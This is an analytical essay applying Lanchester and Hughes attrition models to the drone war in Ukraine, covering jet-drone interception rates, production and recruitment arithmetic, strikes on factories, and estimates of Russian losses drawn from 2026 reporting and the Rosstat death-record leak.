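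Russia then turned to the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, which outran the interceptors. It launched five times as many jet drones in July as in June. In late August, according to The Kyiv Independent, Zelensky said that Ukraine was relying mainly on combat aircraft to stop them. On 26 September he said that Russia had launched more than 2,730 jet drones that month and that Ukraine was intercepting about 55 per cent (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). About 1,230 therefore got through, more than three times the estimate for May, although Russia launched little more than a third as many drones as in May.

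Ukraine's defences then improved. Taradiuk (2026), in *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*, reports that Ukraine was testing five types of faster interceptor by early October. In late October it was stopping nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4s, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that on 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for all jet drones at 80 per cent or more. A model that used May's rate of 95 per cent would have been badly wrong by September, and one that used September's 55 per cent would have been wrong by December.

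If Ukraine stops a share q of L launches, (1 − q) × L drones get through. To get September's 1,230 drones through at 80 per cent interception, Russia would need 1,230 / 0.20, or about 6,150 launches. Zelensky's count stopped on 26 September, so daily figures give a fairer comparison with late November. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones in the week of 22–28 November and Ukraine shot down 871, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

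| Jet drones | Launched per day | Share stopped | Not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 September | 105 | 55% | 47 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |
| Needed to match September at 80% | 236 | 80% | 47 |

Between September and late November, Russia increased its daily launches by about half, yet fewer drones got through.

Russia's reported output is well below 236 a day. Rushton cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate from August of around 3,000 jet drones a month, or 100 a day. UNITED24 Media cites sources in Ukraine's forces who put output at 2,000 a month, or 67 a day. To reach 236 a day, Russia would need roughly two and a half to three and a half times its reported output. Turbojet engines, most of which come from China, limit how fast it can expand production.

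However, the 161 launches a day in late November already exceeded both estimates. Russia may have been using up a stockpile, production may have grown since the summer, or the week may have been unusually heavy. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones in Russia's night attacks during November, about 44 per cent of them jet-powered. That is about 94 jet drones a night, but the count excludes daytime raids.

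Russia also had about 10,000 propeller drones in stock, according to UNITED24 Media. If defenders intercepted 95 per cent of them, 500 would get through. Russia would have to launch almost 25,000 to get 1,230 through, which helps explain why it paid for faster drones instead of building more of the old ones.

Some of the 1,230 drones that Ukraine did not intercept may have crashed or missed their targets. The interception rates all come from Ukrainian officials and vary widely between raids. Four days after Zelensky gave the rate as 55 per cent, the air force reported 84 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

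The figure of 6,100 also depends on Ukraine continuing to stop 80 per cent of the drones in much larger attacks. Suppose a defence can engage only 100 drones, with one shot at each, and each shot has an 80 per cent chance of success. If 100 drones arrive, about 20 get through. If 150 arrive, the extra 50 all get through as well, so an attack 50 per cent larger gets about 70 drones through, 3.5 times as many.

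This could happen in Ukraine. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones, and that air-to-air missiles for the F-16s and the older MiGs were in short supply. If 80 of every 100 jet drones were shot down, F-16s would account for about 32 of them. If the F-16s ran out of missiles and nothing took their place, 52 would get through instead of 20. Russia could then match September's total with only about 2,400 launches.

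### Distance, layers and pursuit

Hughes's equation treats an attack as a single moment, but drones fly past several defences and are within range of each for only part of the journey. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester’s laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) adds distance to the calculation. The model, developed at the US Military Academy at West Point, tracks how many attackers and defenders are at each point along a line. The attackers fly towards a target at constant speed and never shoot back. They pass a fixed defence and meet a mobile defence of drones, which turns round and follows them. Each defence can destroy attackers only within its range.

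In one comparison, the fixed and mobile defences were equally effective when within range of the attackers, but the mobile drones stayed within range for longer. The fixed defence alone left about 55 per cent of the attackers, the mobile defence alone about 10 per cent, and the two together under 6 per cent. A fixed defence could stop 95 per cent of the attackers on its own, but only with about seven times the range it needed when mobile drones provided four-fifths of the defence.

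This advantage depends on the pursuers' speed, and in the model they can fly as fast as the attackers. A jet-powered Geran can outrun an older interceptor, which then has only a brief chance to hit it, much like a gun on the ground. The model may therefore explain why the switch to jets reduced Ukraine's interception rate so much, though it cannot predict the size of the drop.

The model also connects leakage to Hughes's equation. If the defenders survive their attacks and never run out of ammunition, they destroy the same share of a large swarm as of a small one, as in the leakage calculation above. If instead each mobile drone is destroyed along with its target, range is unlimited and there is no fixed defence, losses follow the linear law. Given enough time, 100 interceptors then destroy 100 of 120 attackers and leave 20, as in the subtraction in Hughes's equation. Real defences combine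 both effects, because some shots miss and the supply of interceptors is limited.

Adding a fixed defence reduces the loss of mobile interceptor drones. When the two defences were equally effective and had unlimited range, about 57 per cent of the interceptors remained at the end. When range is limited, the outcome also depends on when the interceptors engage. Engaging early gives them more time to stop the attackers but uses up more of them, while waiting lets the fixed defence destroy some of the attackers first. Randow and colleagues describe these results as illustrations and leave calibration against combat data to future work.

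*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates battles between drones that shoot at each other. The drones are fully autonomous, unlike most of those in Ukraine. An attacking swarm flies towards a valuable target and tries to steer around the defenders, which fly straight at the swarm's centre. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy and has some probability of destroying it. The simulations pitted 50 to 100 attackers against 30 to 400 defenders and varied the range and rate of fire of their weapons.

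The results from all these combinations fell close to a single curve once Clark and colleagues replaced the number of attackers with an "effective" number:

effective attackers = C × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

C depends on the range of the weapons. To succeed, the defenders need to number about twice the effective attackers. Doubling the attackers' rate of fire has the same effect as multiplying their number by about 1.5. The equivalent multiplier would be about 1.4 under the square law and 2 under the linear law, so this simulated battle is closer to the square law. That makes sense, since these drones can aim and keep firing.

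Clark and colleagues also compare two types of defender against 50 attackers. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two-thirds of their range, while the other matches them in both. By their formula, the defence needs about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones to succeed. The longer-range drone is therefore the better buy unless it costs over 20 per cent more. When the defenders' range was very short, the attackers could fly around them, which raised the effective number of attackers by a factor of 10 to 100.

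The results hold for the simulation, and Clark and colleagues leave tests with real drones to separate research. The simulated machines can fire repeatedly, whereas a Geran explodes once and most interceptors are used up when they hit, so the exponent of 0.6 should not be applied to the air war over Ukraine.

### Dispersal and the final assault

Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, applies both theories to ground combat in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025). He argues that an army needs many troops together to take or hold a position, but that cheap drones can find and destroy such a group before it arrives. He calls this the "mass effect". He writes that Hughes's equations favour dispersal at long range. Once the attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, Lanchester's laws apply and they should concentrate quickly to take the position. They then have to spread out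 again before more drones find them.

Hughes's work supports only part of this. He found that dispersal becomes attractive when one attacker can destroy several targets, but that a force with strong defences may do better by concentrating them. In the earlier example, substations that defended each other could stop 100 drones sent at any of them, while 12 drones were enough against an isolated one. Davis's advice therefore suits infantry who have few ways to shoot drones down, but units with many interceptors may be safer together.

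The basic equation also leaves out spacing. Dispersal helps because spread-out forces are harder to find and because one explosion hits fewer people. Hughes accounted for the first effect in an extended version of the equation by adding a scouting factor between 0 and 1.

Davis's own example also shows why concentration can sometimes help against drones. He calculates that an operator flying one FPV drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before it came close enough to fire back. At the one-in-ten success rate he uses for such drones, the tank has about a 53 per cent chance of surviving one operator and a 15 per cent chance of surviving three, who could attack it 18 times.

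If ten tanks approach those three operators one after another, each faces 18 attacks, and on average only one or two survive. If all ten approach together, they share the 18 attacks, which destroy fewer than two of them. Approaching together protects the tanks here because the number of operators limits the losses.

Davis could reply that a large column attracts far more attention than a single tank, since he writes that big formations set off more sensors and draw in more drones and artillery. In this example, moving together would lose its advantage if the column drew about ten times as many attacks as a lone tank. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the enemy can bring in more crews, and Davis gives no figures for that.

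The Russian column at Pokrovsk fits his view only in part, because the weather, not the Russians, had blinded the drones. His claim about the final assault rests on Lanchester's theory rather than on data from assaults, and the square law has fitted land battles poorly.

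## Production and recruitment as terms in the equations

The square law and Hughes's equation both leave out the people and machines that join the fight after it starts, who may be the majority in a long war. Adding them is an old idea. Engel's model of Iwo Jima had a term for the American troops who came ashore each day. MacKay writes that first-year undergraduates can solve the equations with reinforcements included.

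### The square law with replacement

Let r be the number of recruits and p the number of newly built machines that reach the front each day. Earlier equations used p for other things. The coefficients m and h are as before, and the machines are again ground robots that people steer by radio and that survive their own attacks.

dH/dt = r − mM

dM/dt = p − hH

Both forces stay the same size if M = r/m and H = p/h, because each then gains as many units as it loses. With h = 0.04, m = 0.01, r = 30 recruits a day and p = 80 machines a day, this happens at 2,000 soldiers and 3,000 machines.

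This balance is unstable. If ten extra machines arrive, the army loses slightly more soldiers than it receives, so it shrinks and destroys fewer machines, and the fleet grows further. The imbalance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every T days, where T = 1/√(mh), or 50 days here. Ten extra machines in a fleet of 3,000 would be enough to eliminate the army after about 11 months.

To find the winner from any starting point, take the difference D = M − √(h/m) × H. The two equations give

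dD/dt = D/T + p − √(h/m) × r

If the right-hand side is positive at the start, D keeps growing and the soldiers run out. If it is negative, D keeps falling and the machines run out. Multiplying by T and rearranging shows that the machines win if

M + pT > √(h/m) × (H + rT)

A side's strength is its starting stock plus T days of replacements, and one soldier equals √(h/m) machines. If each side starts with 1,000, T is 50 days and one soldier equals two machines, an army gaining 30 recruits a day has a strength of 2 × (1,000 + 30 × 50) = 5,000, measured in machines. A fleet gaining p machines a day has a strength of 1,000 + 50p, so the machines win if more than 80 arrive a day. Sixty of those match the 30 recruits, and the other 20 make up for the fleet's weaker start.

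| Machines built per day | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 60 | Fleet grows until day 27 and runs out on day 85 |
| 80 | Forces approach 2,000 soldiers and 3,000 machines |
| 81 | Army grows until day 110 and runs out on day 254 |
| 100 | Army grows until day 40 and runs out on day 112 |

In all four cases both forces grow for the first few weeks, so early growth says little about who will win.

The value of T determines how much production matters compared with stocks. Here T is 50 days, so 1,000 machines in stock are worth as much as 20 more machines a day. If both attrition coefficients were a tenth as large, T would be 500 days and the same stock would be worth only two more machines a day. Production therefore matters most in slow wars, while the outcome of a fast war depends mainly on the forces each side has at the start.

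Taylor (1982) showed in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for lanchester-type combat* that replacements change how the solutions behave and make the winner harder to predict. The equations can produce negative troop numbers unless the analyst switches off the losses at the right time. The rule above avoids this if both replacement rates are constant and positive and the calculation stops when one force reaches zero.

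Ning (1984), in *Equilibrium Solutions, Stabilities and Dynamics of Lanchester's Equations*, studied a fuller version with unaimed fire and several types of force. This version can have more than one balance point. Using Korean War data as an example, Ning concluded that a commander can exploit an unstable balance to influence the outcome, especially when total resources are large.

### Delays and repair

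Replacements add less strength the later they arrive, because the imbalance grows while a side waits for them. A machine that arrives in d days adds e^(−d/T) times as much strength as one at the front today. If a new production line builds 20 machines a day and T is 50 days, the line adds as much strength as 1,000 machines at the front today if deliveries start at once, and about 370 if they start after 50 days. If they start after 180 days, roughly the longest wait for parts that Zarubin described, the figure is 27, provided the fleet survives until then.

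A supply chain's delay matters only when the rate changes. At a constant rate, a full supply chain delivers the same number every day, however long it is. Ukraine's defence ministry ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 but received only about 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (Receiving 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline.) A lag between order and delivery would explain the gap, but so would factories falling behind.

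Repair has the same effect as making the machines harder to destroy. If mechanics quickly return half the damaged robots to the fleet, the effective value of h falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The machines then need about 48 new robots a day to win, down from 80. Treating wounded soldiers and returning them to their units lowers m in the same way.

### Replacement that slows near a limit

Constant replacement is a strong assumption. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, assumes instead that each side can support only a certain number of troops at the front, and that its replacement rate falls towards zero as it approaches that limit. Let a be the share of the gap between its current size and its limit that the army fills each day, and f the same share for the fleet:

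dH/dt = a(Hmax − H) − mM

dM/dt = f(Mmax − M) − hH

The balance is now stable if mh < af, meaning that replacement is fast compared with the fighting. The two limits must also be similar enough that neither side can wipe out the other.

Suppose the army's limit is 2,000 soldiers, the fleet's is 4,000 machines, and each side fills 3 per cent of the gap between its current strength and its limit per day. The forces balance at 1,200 soldiers and 2,400 machines, with the army losing and replacing 24 soldiers a day and the fleet 48 machines. If ten extra machines arrive, their effect fades, so the result is a stalemate with steady losses.

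Bellany argues that this is the normal condition of modern war, citing John Voevodsky's data on the American Civil War, the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. In each war, the number of troops at the front rose quickly at first and then levelled off, as the model predicts. For the Western Front in the First World War, Bellany estimates that attrition was about 0.71 times as fast as replacement, which meets the condition for stability.

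The evidence is suggestive at best. The First World War was the only one of the five with good enough data for this calculation, and even there Bellany had to assume that both sides were equally effective. Troop numbers could also have leveled off simply because governments decided to send no more. The model keeps the limit fixed, so heavier losses widen the gap and speed up recruitment. In reality, heavy losses may use up the people most willing or able to serve, which would lower the limit.

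The limit for machines is also unclear. A factory can keep building after the army has enough, but robots without crews, radio channels or spare parts add nothing at the front. The limit for a fleet that people control may therefore depend on how many people are available to control it.

### The break-even output for expendable machines

An FPV drone that a pilot flies into a target needs the launch equation instead. With recruits added, and with k for the average number of soldiers that each of the L daily launches puts out of action, it becomes

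dH/dt = r − kL

The army stays the same size if L = r/k, where L is the number of drones launched per day, r is the number of recruits per day and k is the average number of casualties per launch. If every drone built is launched, r/k is also the break-even output. With 30 recruits a day and one casualty for every ten launches, the break-even output is 30 / 0.1 = 300 drones a day. If only one launch in 20 causes a casualty, it is 600.

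This formula does not include the size of the army, and the imbalance grows by the same amount each day instead of compounding. At 400 launches a day, the army loses 40 soldiers and receives 30, so 1,000 soldiers would last 100 days.

The army would probably last longer than it would if k were constant, because targets become harder to find as the army shrinks. If k falls in proportion to the number of soldiers, an army facing 400 launches a day would stop shrinking at 750 soldiers. At that size k is 0.075, so the drones put 30 soldiers out of action each day, the same number that arrive. Launching more drones than the break-even number may therefore shrink the army without eliminating it.

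Not every drone produced is launched. If a quarter of the drones break, go to training or never reach a crew, break-even output rises from 300 to 400 a day. The number of crews also limits launches. The 100 crews in the earlier example launch 200 drones a day, so they could not reach break-even, and any output above 200 would go into storage.

A force that needs 300 drones a day but receives 250 can cover the shortage for 100 days with 5,000 in storage. A sudden drop in effectiveness requires a much larger stock. If new jamming halved k, the force would have to launch 600 drones a day. If output took 180 days to rise, the force would need 54,000 drones in storage to cover the extra 300 a day.

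### National output

The largest figures come from Ukraine. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Zelensky put output at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts 2026 output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million. The figures are compatible if most of the 10 million are FPV drones. They imply that FPV output has roughly doubled or tripled since 2025, depending on which 2025 estimate is right.

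The best recent estimates of Russian production cover long-range drones, which fly to targets that people have chosen. Ukrainian military intelligence put output at about 10,000 a month in October 2026, as reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. That total includes unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones.

| Drones | Reported output | Average per day |
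|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all types | 10 million a year | 27,400 |
| Ukraine, FPV | 8–9 million a year | 21,900–24,700 |
| Russia, long-range, all types | 10,000 a month | 330 |
| Russia, jet-powered | 4,000 a month | 130 |
| Russia, Geran-2 | 2,000 a month | 66 |

The Ukrainian and Russian rows are not comparable, because the Russian ones leave out FPV drones. The estimate of 4,000 jet drones a month is a third higher than the August estimate but below Russia's launch rate in late November. Russia was therefore probably using up some of its stock. NV put that stock at about 6,200 Gerans of all types, well below the 10,000 propeller drones that UNITED24 Media reported, so estimates of how long it will last vary widely.

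How long Russia can keep firing missiles depends on production as well as stock. *How many more missiles does Russia have* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russia fired at least 1,858 missiles between the start of the year and 27 August, or about 235 a month. NV magazine's monthly production figures for six main types add up to about 225. This fits the magazine's finding that stocks had barely changed since July, although the sum omits some types and uses the highest estimate for others. Russia had only about 115 Iskander-M ballistic missiles in October. At 100 launches a month, they would last a little over a month without new production, but more than three months with the reported output of 65 a month.

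Several reports suggest that Ukraine's arms industry may have stopped growing. Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) attributes the industry's rapid growth since the invasion largely to European funding. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ* that output of the Neptune cruise missile will stay below 1,000 this year. But a limit on cruise missile production is weak evidence of a limit on small quadcopters. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* that Ukraine plans to double its drone supplies with European support.

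Comparable recent totals for the United States and China are hard to establish. American production rates for conventional weapons do appear in Kancs (2025), in *European Defence Readiness*, a study for the European Commission's research service, which uses them because it had no comparable European rates. It calculates the time needed to rebuild a stock as

rebuilding time = number needed / output per year + delivery time

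Even with factories working as many shifts as possible, European countries would need almost 16 years on average to rebuild their tank fleets to their 1990 level. Kancs also estimates that, at maximum output, a force can replace losses of up to 9.5 per cent of its tanks or 20.8 per cent of its mortars in each period.

By the same formula, Ukraine would need only about five weeks to build a reserve of one million drones at a production rate of 10 million a year, but the parts might take six months to arrive. Production is the slow step for tanks, but for small drones it may be the delivery of parts.

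### Parts, practice and money

A factory can build only as many drones as its scarcest part allows. If it has motors for 500 and batteries for 300, it can build only 300. Ukraine's FPV drones and Russia's jet drones depend on Chinese parts, so a Chinese export ban could reduce p for either side or both.

An average share of imports can understate this risk. Kancs estimates that inputs from China, including those that pass through other countries, make up 9.9 per cent of the European arms industry's output on average, ranging from 7.1 per cent in Finland to 13.1 per cent in Germany. But China supplies 78.5 per cent of the industry's nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of gunpowder. If those deliveries stopped, ammunition output could fall by far more than a tenth. These figures cover weapons, ammunition and military vehicles, so the share for drones may be quite different. China's own arms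 industry depends much less on Europe. Inputs from France, for example, make up only 1.2 per cent of its output.

Practice makes production cheaper. The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed per aircraft fell by roughly a fifth each time total output doubled. If the same held for the full cost of a drone, a firm whose total output rose from 100,000 drones to 800,000 would roughly halve its cost per drone, and a fixed budget would buy about twice as many. Frequent design changes reduce this benefit because workers have to learn each new design. Practice explains only part of the fall in the Geran's price since 2022, because the earlier figure is a purchase price and the later one is an estimate for Russian production.

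Large production runs also lower costs, so Ukrainian firms that disperse production to protect it from missiles lose some of this saving. Kancs describes a similar loss in Europe, where governments prefer domestic suppliers and so field 19 types of tank, compared with one in the United States.

At Zarubin's price of $360, 10 million small drones a year would cost $3.6 billion. The state has to fund them from the same budget as soldiers' pay, though foreign aid can increase that budget. For Ukraine, p therefore depends partly on decisions by European governments.

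### Pay, population and training

Recruitment has no equivalent of a cheaper production method. In Bellany's model, the number of troops a country can support depends on the size and age of its population, its economy and its allies. Higher pay may attract more volunteers, but each increase has to persuade people whom the previous offer did not. If the army pays all new recruits the higher amount, the cost per recruit rises.

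Training delays recruits just as shipping delays parts. If an army that receives 30 recruits a day cuts training from 60 days to 30, it gets 900 soldiers early. After that it receives 30 a day again, but they may be less skilled, which would cause a lasting drop in h and perhaps a rise in m. An army close to collapse may still accept this, because fully trained soldiers might arrive too late to help much.

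Drone crews need training too, so launches may rise well after p does.

### Attacks on factories and repair

A side can also try to lower its opponent's replacement rate. In the example with limits, the fleet survives as long as its factories fill at least 2 per cent of the gap each day. If attacks reduce that share from 3 per cent to just below 2, the stalemate ends and the army destroys the whole fleet. Bellany argues that a stalemate at the front makes such attacks easier, because a side can divert some effort to them without losing ground.

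Bellany's main example is the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which bombing and an arms embargo reduced Iraq's ability to supply its troops before the ground war began. The argument applies less well to forces with short supply lines, such as guerrillas. Ukraine's scattered drone workshops are also harder to cut off than a large army supplied by a few roads.

*Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* examines when it is worth attacking supplies first. In the model, an army called Blue fights several groups, each with its own supply unit. The supply units do not shoot, but each group's fire weakens as Blue destroys its supply unit. Each possible target has a "threatening rate", which is how quickly Blue can reduce the enemy's fire by attacking it. Blue should aim all its fire at the target with the highest rate and recalculate the rates once that target is destroyed.

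In one simulated battle, 350 Blue soldiers face two groups. The second has 150 fighters and 40 suppliers, and without supplies each fighter's attrition coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Each supplier therefore supports 150 × 0.4 / 40 = 1.5 units of fire, more than twice what one fighter delivers. Blue destroys suppliers a little more slowly than fighters, but attacking suppliers first is still the best choice because it reduces enemy fire at a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for attacking fighters.

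The first group has 50 suppliers for only 120 fighters, and its suppliers have a rate of 0.29. If Blue attacks them first, it loses a battle it would have won by ignoring supplies altogether. Attacking supplies is therefore worthwhile when a few suppliers support many fighters and are easy to hit, but it can be a serious mistake otherwise.

The rule is proved only for one stage of the battle at a time, and each simulation compares it with just two other plans. The supply units affect how well fighters fight rather than how many arrive, so the model suits ammunition depots or control stations better than factories.

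The equations with constant replacement give a rough way to compare striking a factory with destroying robots at the front. Suppose a strike closes a factory that builds 20 robots a day for 30 days. The fleet loses 600 robots, but the later ones count for less, so the strike is equivalent to destroying about 450 robots at the front. If robots normally take 60 days to reach the front, the effect is delayed by 60 days and the equivalent falls to about 136. In that case, an attacker who could destroy 200 robots at the front with the same effort would do better to do that. For expendable drones, the strike may have no effect if the crews have 30 days of supplies in storage.

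The outcome then depends on how long the factory stays closed. The military analyst Roger McDermott makes a similar argument about Russia in *Breaking the Russian combat power floor* (2026). An army's combat power, he writes, starts to fall only when it loses people and equipment faster than it can repair, replace or reorganise them. A destroyed tank is physical attrition, but it becomes functional attrition only if the unit cannot find a substitute in time for its next task. The substitute may be an older vehicle, a different road or a less experienced soldier with a simpler job.

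In *Russia's Most Dangerous Military Adaptation Is Recovery*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, McDermott calls the time a damaged system needs to work well enough again its "restoration tempo". He measures it in hours and days, for headquarters and supply networks as well as weapons. This adds to r and p, because a force can recover its numbers and still fight less well. A worse substitute would appear in the equations as a lower attrition coefficient.

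McDermott explains how Russia can keep attacking despite severe losses, but the explanation is difficult to test without measurements of repair times. In November 2026 Ukraine reported strikes on a repair facility in Russia's Kursk region and on an aircraft repair plant in Staraya Russa. McDermott notes that no one can tell from public information how long either site was out of action, so it is impossible to calculate how much the strikes reduced Russia's replacement rate.

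Russia also attacks Ukrainian industry, including the Kharkiv Aviation Plant in October 2026. Vivdych reports that some Ukrainian firms have moved to Estonia or the United States. In November, the British and Ukrainian defence ministers signed arrangements to build Ukrainian mid-range and long-range strike drones jointly, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони middle strike та deep strike вироблятимуть у Британії*. The longer delivery time from abroad reduces supply only slightly. If shipping takes an extra week, Ukraine loses a single week of output, and then drones arrive at the same rate as before. Russia could cut off this supply only by attacking another country or the shipments.

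## Drones against infantry in Ukraine: a test of the replacement arithmetic

In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month, the same as Zelensky's, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Defense minister reveals Ukraine's strategic goal* (2026). *Does Russia Have Enough Soldiers to Keep Waging War Against Ukraine?* (Kuznets, 2026) estimates that Russia had been recruiting 30,000 to 40,000 contract soldiers a month. Losses of 50,000 would therefore exceed the break-even rate and shrink its army, unless many of the wounded returned. Fedorov said that Ukraine had confirmed 35,000 losses on video in December. He later called the approach the "mathematics of war", according to Euromaidan Press' *Mobilization gap* (2026).

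Fedorov had been defense minister for six months when Zelensky dismissed him in July (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). Yevhen Khmara, a former special forces commander in the security service, replaced him (Orlova, 2026, *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's Defense Ministry*). The ministry has continued to publish the counts. Human pilots fly most of the drones behind those counts by remote control.

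### What the points system does

The system that awards units points for confirmed hits also supplies the ministry's data. Crews upload video of each hit to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, and the state technology cluster Brave1 checks the video. The ministry can then see which units and weapons work best, and units with more hits get more drones.

Giving more drones to the more effective brigades can raise the number of casualties without any extra production. Suppose two brigades each receive 100 drones a day, and one puts 12 soldiers out of action while the other puts out four, for a total of 16. If the better brigade earns enough points to take 50 drones from the other, and each brigade's casualties per drone stay the same, the total rises to 20. But a crew facing constant assaults finds more targets than an equally skilled crew on a quiet stretch, so part of the difference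 may come from the location. Moving more drones to the busy stretch would then achieve less than expected from the first brigade's record.

Robert Brovdi, the commander of the drone forces, wants at least 30 per cent of strikes to hit personnel, and the share over the first 11 months was 29.59 per cent, according to Censor.NET's *Russia's losses have exceeded its mobilization numbers for fifth consecutive month* (2026). Most confirmed hits were therefore on equipment, vehicles, other drones and positions.

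### Losses and recruits in 2026

Ukraine publishes two series of Russian losses. The General Staff's estimates cover losses from all causes and, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026), don't separate the killed from the wounded. The defence ministry counts only drone-inflicted casualties that it has confirmed on video. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the ministry's series up to 25 October.

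The best outside estimate of recruitment comes from Janis Kluge, a German economist who works from Russian spending on signing bonuses. Kluge (2026) estimates in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* that Russia signed 30,200 contracts in November and 327,000 in the year so far, compared with 371,000 by the same point in 2025. Figures for earlier months come from *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026*, *Federal budget data shows 71,216 new contract soldiers in Q1 2026* and Kluge's October estimate, which UNITED24 Media cites in *Russia Is Losing More Troops Than It Recruits*. In the table, ~ marks an average over several months or a figure calculated by subtraction.

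| 2026 | Losses, all causes | Losses to drones | Contracts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | ~36,800 | 29,572 | ~23,700 |
| February | ~36,800 | 26,204 | ~23,700 |
| March | ~36,800 | 33,989 | ~23,700 |
| April | ~36,800 | 33,961 | ~29,000 |
| May | ~36,800 | 30,548 | ~33,500 |
| June | ~36,800 | 27,072 | ~33,500 |
| July | ~36,800 | 30,272 | ~33,500 |
| August | ~36,800 | 29,554 | ~33,500 |
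| September | ~36,800 | 32,739 | ~29,000 |
| October | 54,400 | 27,829 (to 25 October) | 34,000 |
| November | 68,104 | not available | 30,200 |

By late October the ministry had attributed 302,000 casualties to drones, and by the end of that month Russia had signed about 297,000 contracts. Drones alone had therefore put roughly one soldier out of action for every recruit.

Whether Ukraine reached the 50,000 goal depends on which count is used. The General Staff's estimates passed it in October and November. But Fedorov had measured progress by video-confirmed losses, which UNITED24 Media puts at just over 41,000 for October, counting all weapons. That was also a record, so losses probably rose, but by less than the General Staff's figures suggest.

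Fedorov had said much earlier that Russian losses had passed the break-even point. After April he said that Russia had failed to replace its losses for five months, because it had recruited 148,400 people since December and lost 156,735 to drones. The gap is only about 5 per cent of the losses. It would disappear if more than one casualty in 19 recovered and returned to the front. Adding losses to artillery and mines would widen it. The ministry has since reduced its count for April from 35,203 to 33,961, which removes 15 per cent of the gap.

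The recruitment figures are disputed too. Dmitry Medvedev, who heads Russia's recruitment commission, claims more than 392,000 contracts in 2026, nearly 20 per cent more than Kluge's estimate, according to The Insider's *Russia reports recruiting 1.9 million troops since 2023* (2026). Part of the difference may be real recruits whom estimates based on bonuses can miss. For example, prisoners who sign contracts while serving their sentences no longer receive the federal bonus. By Medvedev's figures, Russia recruited 127,000 people from January to April, slightly more than the roughly 124,000 it lost to drones. By Kluge's, recruitment fell about 24,000 short of those losses.

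### The Rosstat leak

In November 2026 two hacker groups, the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, gave journalists death records from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. In *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), Mediazona reports that it reduced the overlapping files to 11.66 million separate deaths from all causes since 2021. It compared the records with its own list of named soldiers, the inheritance register, court rulings and statistics Rosstat had already published. The records matched these sources, and Mediazona concluded that the data were genuine.

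Individual records show at least 490,000 dead Russian soldiers by the end of September, and Russia registers many deaths late. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024, and adds an estimate for missing soldiers whose deaths Russia has yet to register. The total in Meduza's news report, *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026*, includes about 230,000 deaths estimated with a statistical model of how long registration takes.

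Late registration also makes the monthly figures hard to use. Kuznets writes that since autumn 2024 commanders have been asking courts en masse to declare missing soldiers dead, possibly because the defence ministry is reluctant to replace a man who is only missing. A rise in registered deaths can therefore come from the late registration of soldiers killed in battles a year earlier.

Even so, the leak makes several other estimates look too low. A total of 720,000 deaths is an average of about 430 a day since February 2022. In July CSIS estimated 400,000 to 450,000 deaths up to June 2026, and Kuznets wrote in February that the total at the end of 2025 did not exceed 400,000. Kluge's *Russian recruitment fell by 20% in Q1/2026* found that the regions were paying compensation for 250 to 300 dead soldiers a day in early 2026, but families of missing men may wait a long time for payment.

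The 720,000 dead in the leak would be about 29 per cent of the people who have served on the Russian side, whom The Insider estimates at about 2.5 million, possibly with some counted twice. UNITED24 Media overstates the share when it writes that roughly every second soldier who goes to war in Ukraine dies there. It compares the dead with the General Staff's figure of 1.6 million casualties, which leaves out everyone who served without becoming a casualty.

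Permanent losses also include the badly wounded, and Kuznets gives ratios for them from earlier wars. The Soviet army in the Second World War discharged 0.43 soldiers for each one dead or missing, and the British army in Afghanistan had 1.3 seriously wounded for each death. At 430 deaths a day, these ratios give 615 to 990 permanent losses a day, or about 19,000 to 30,000 a month.

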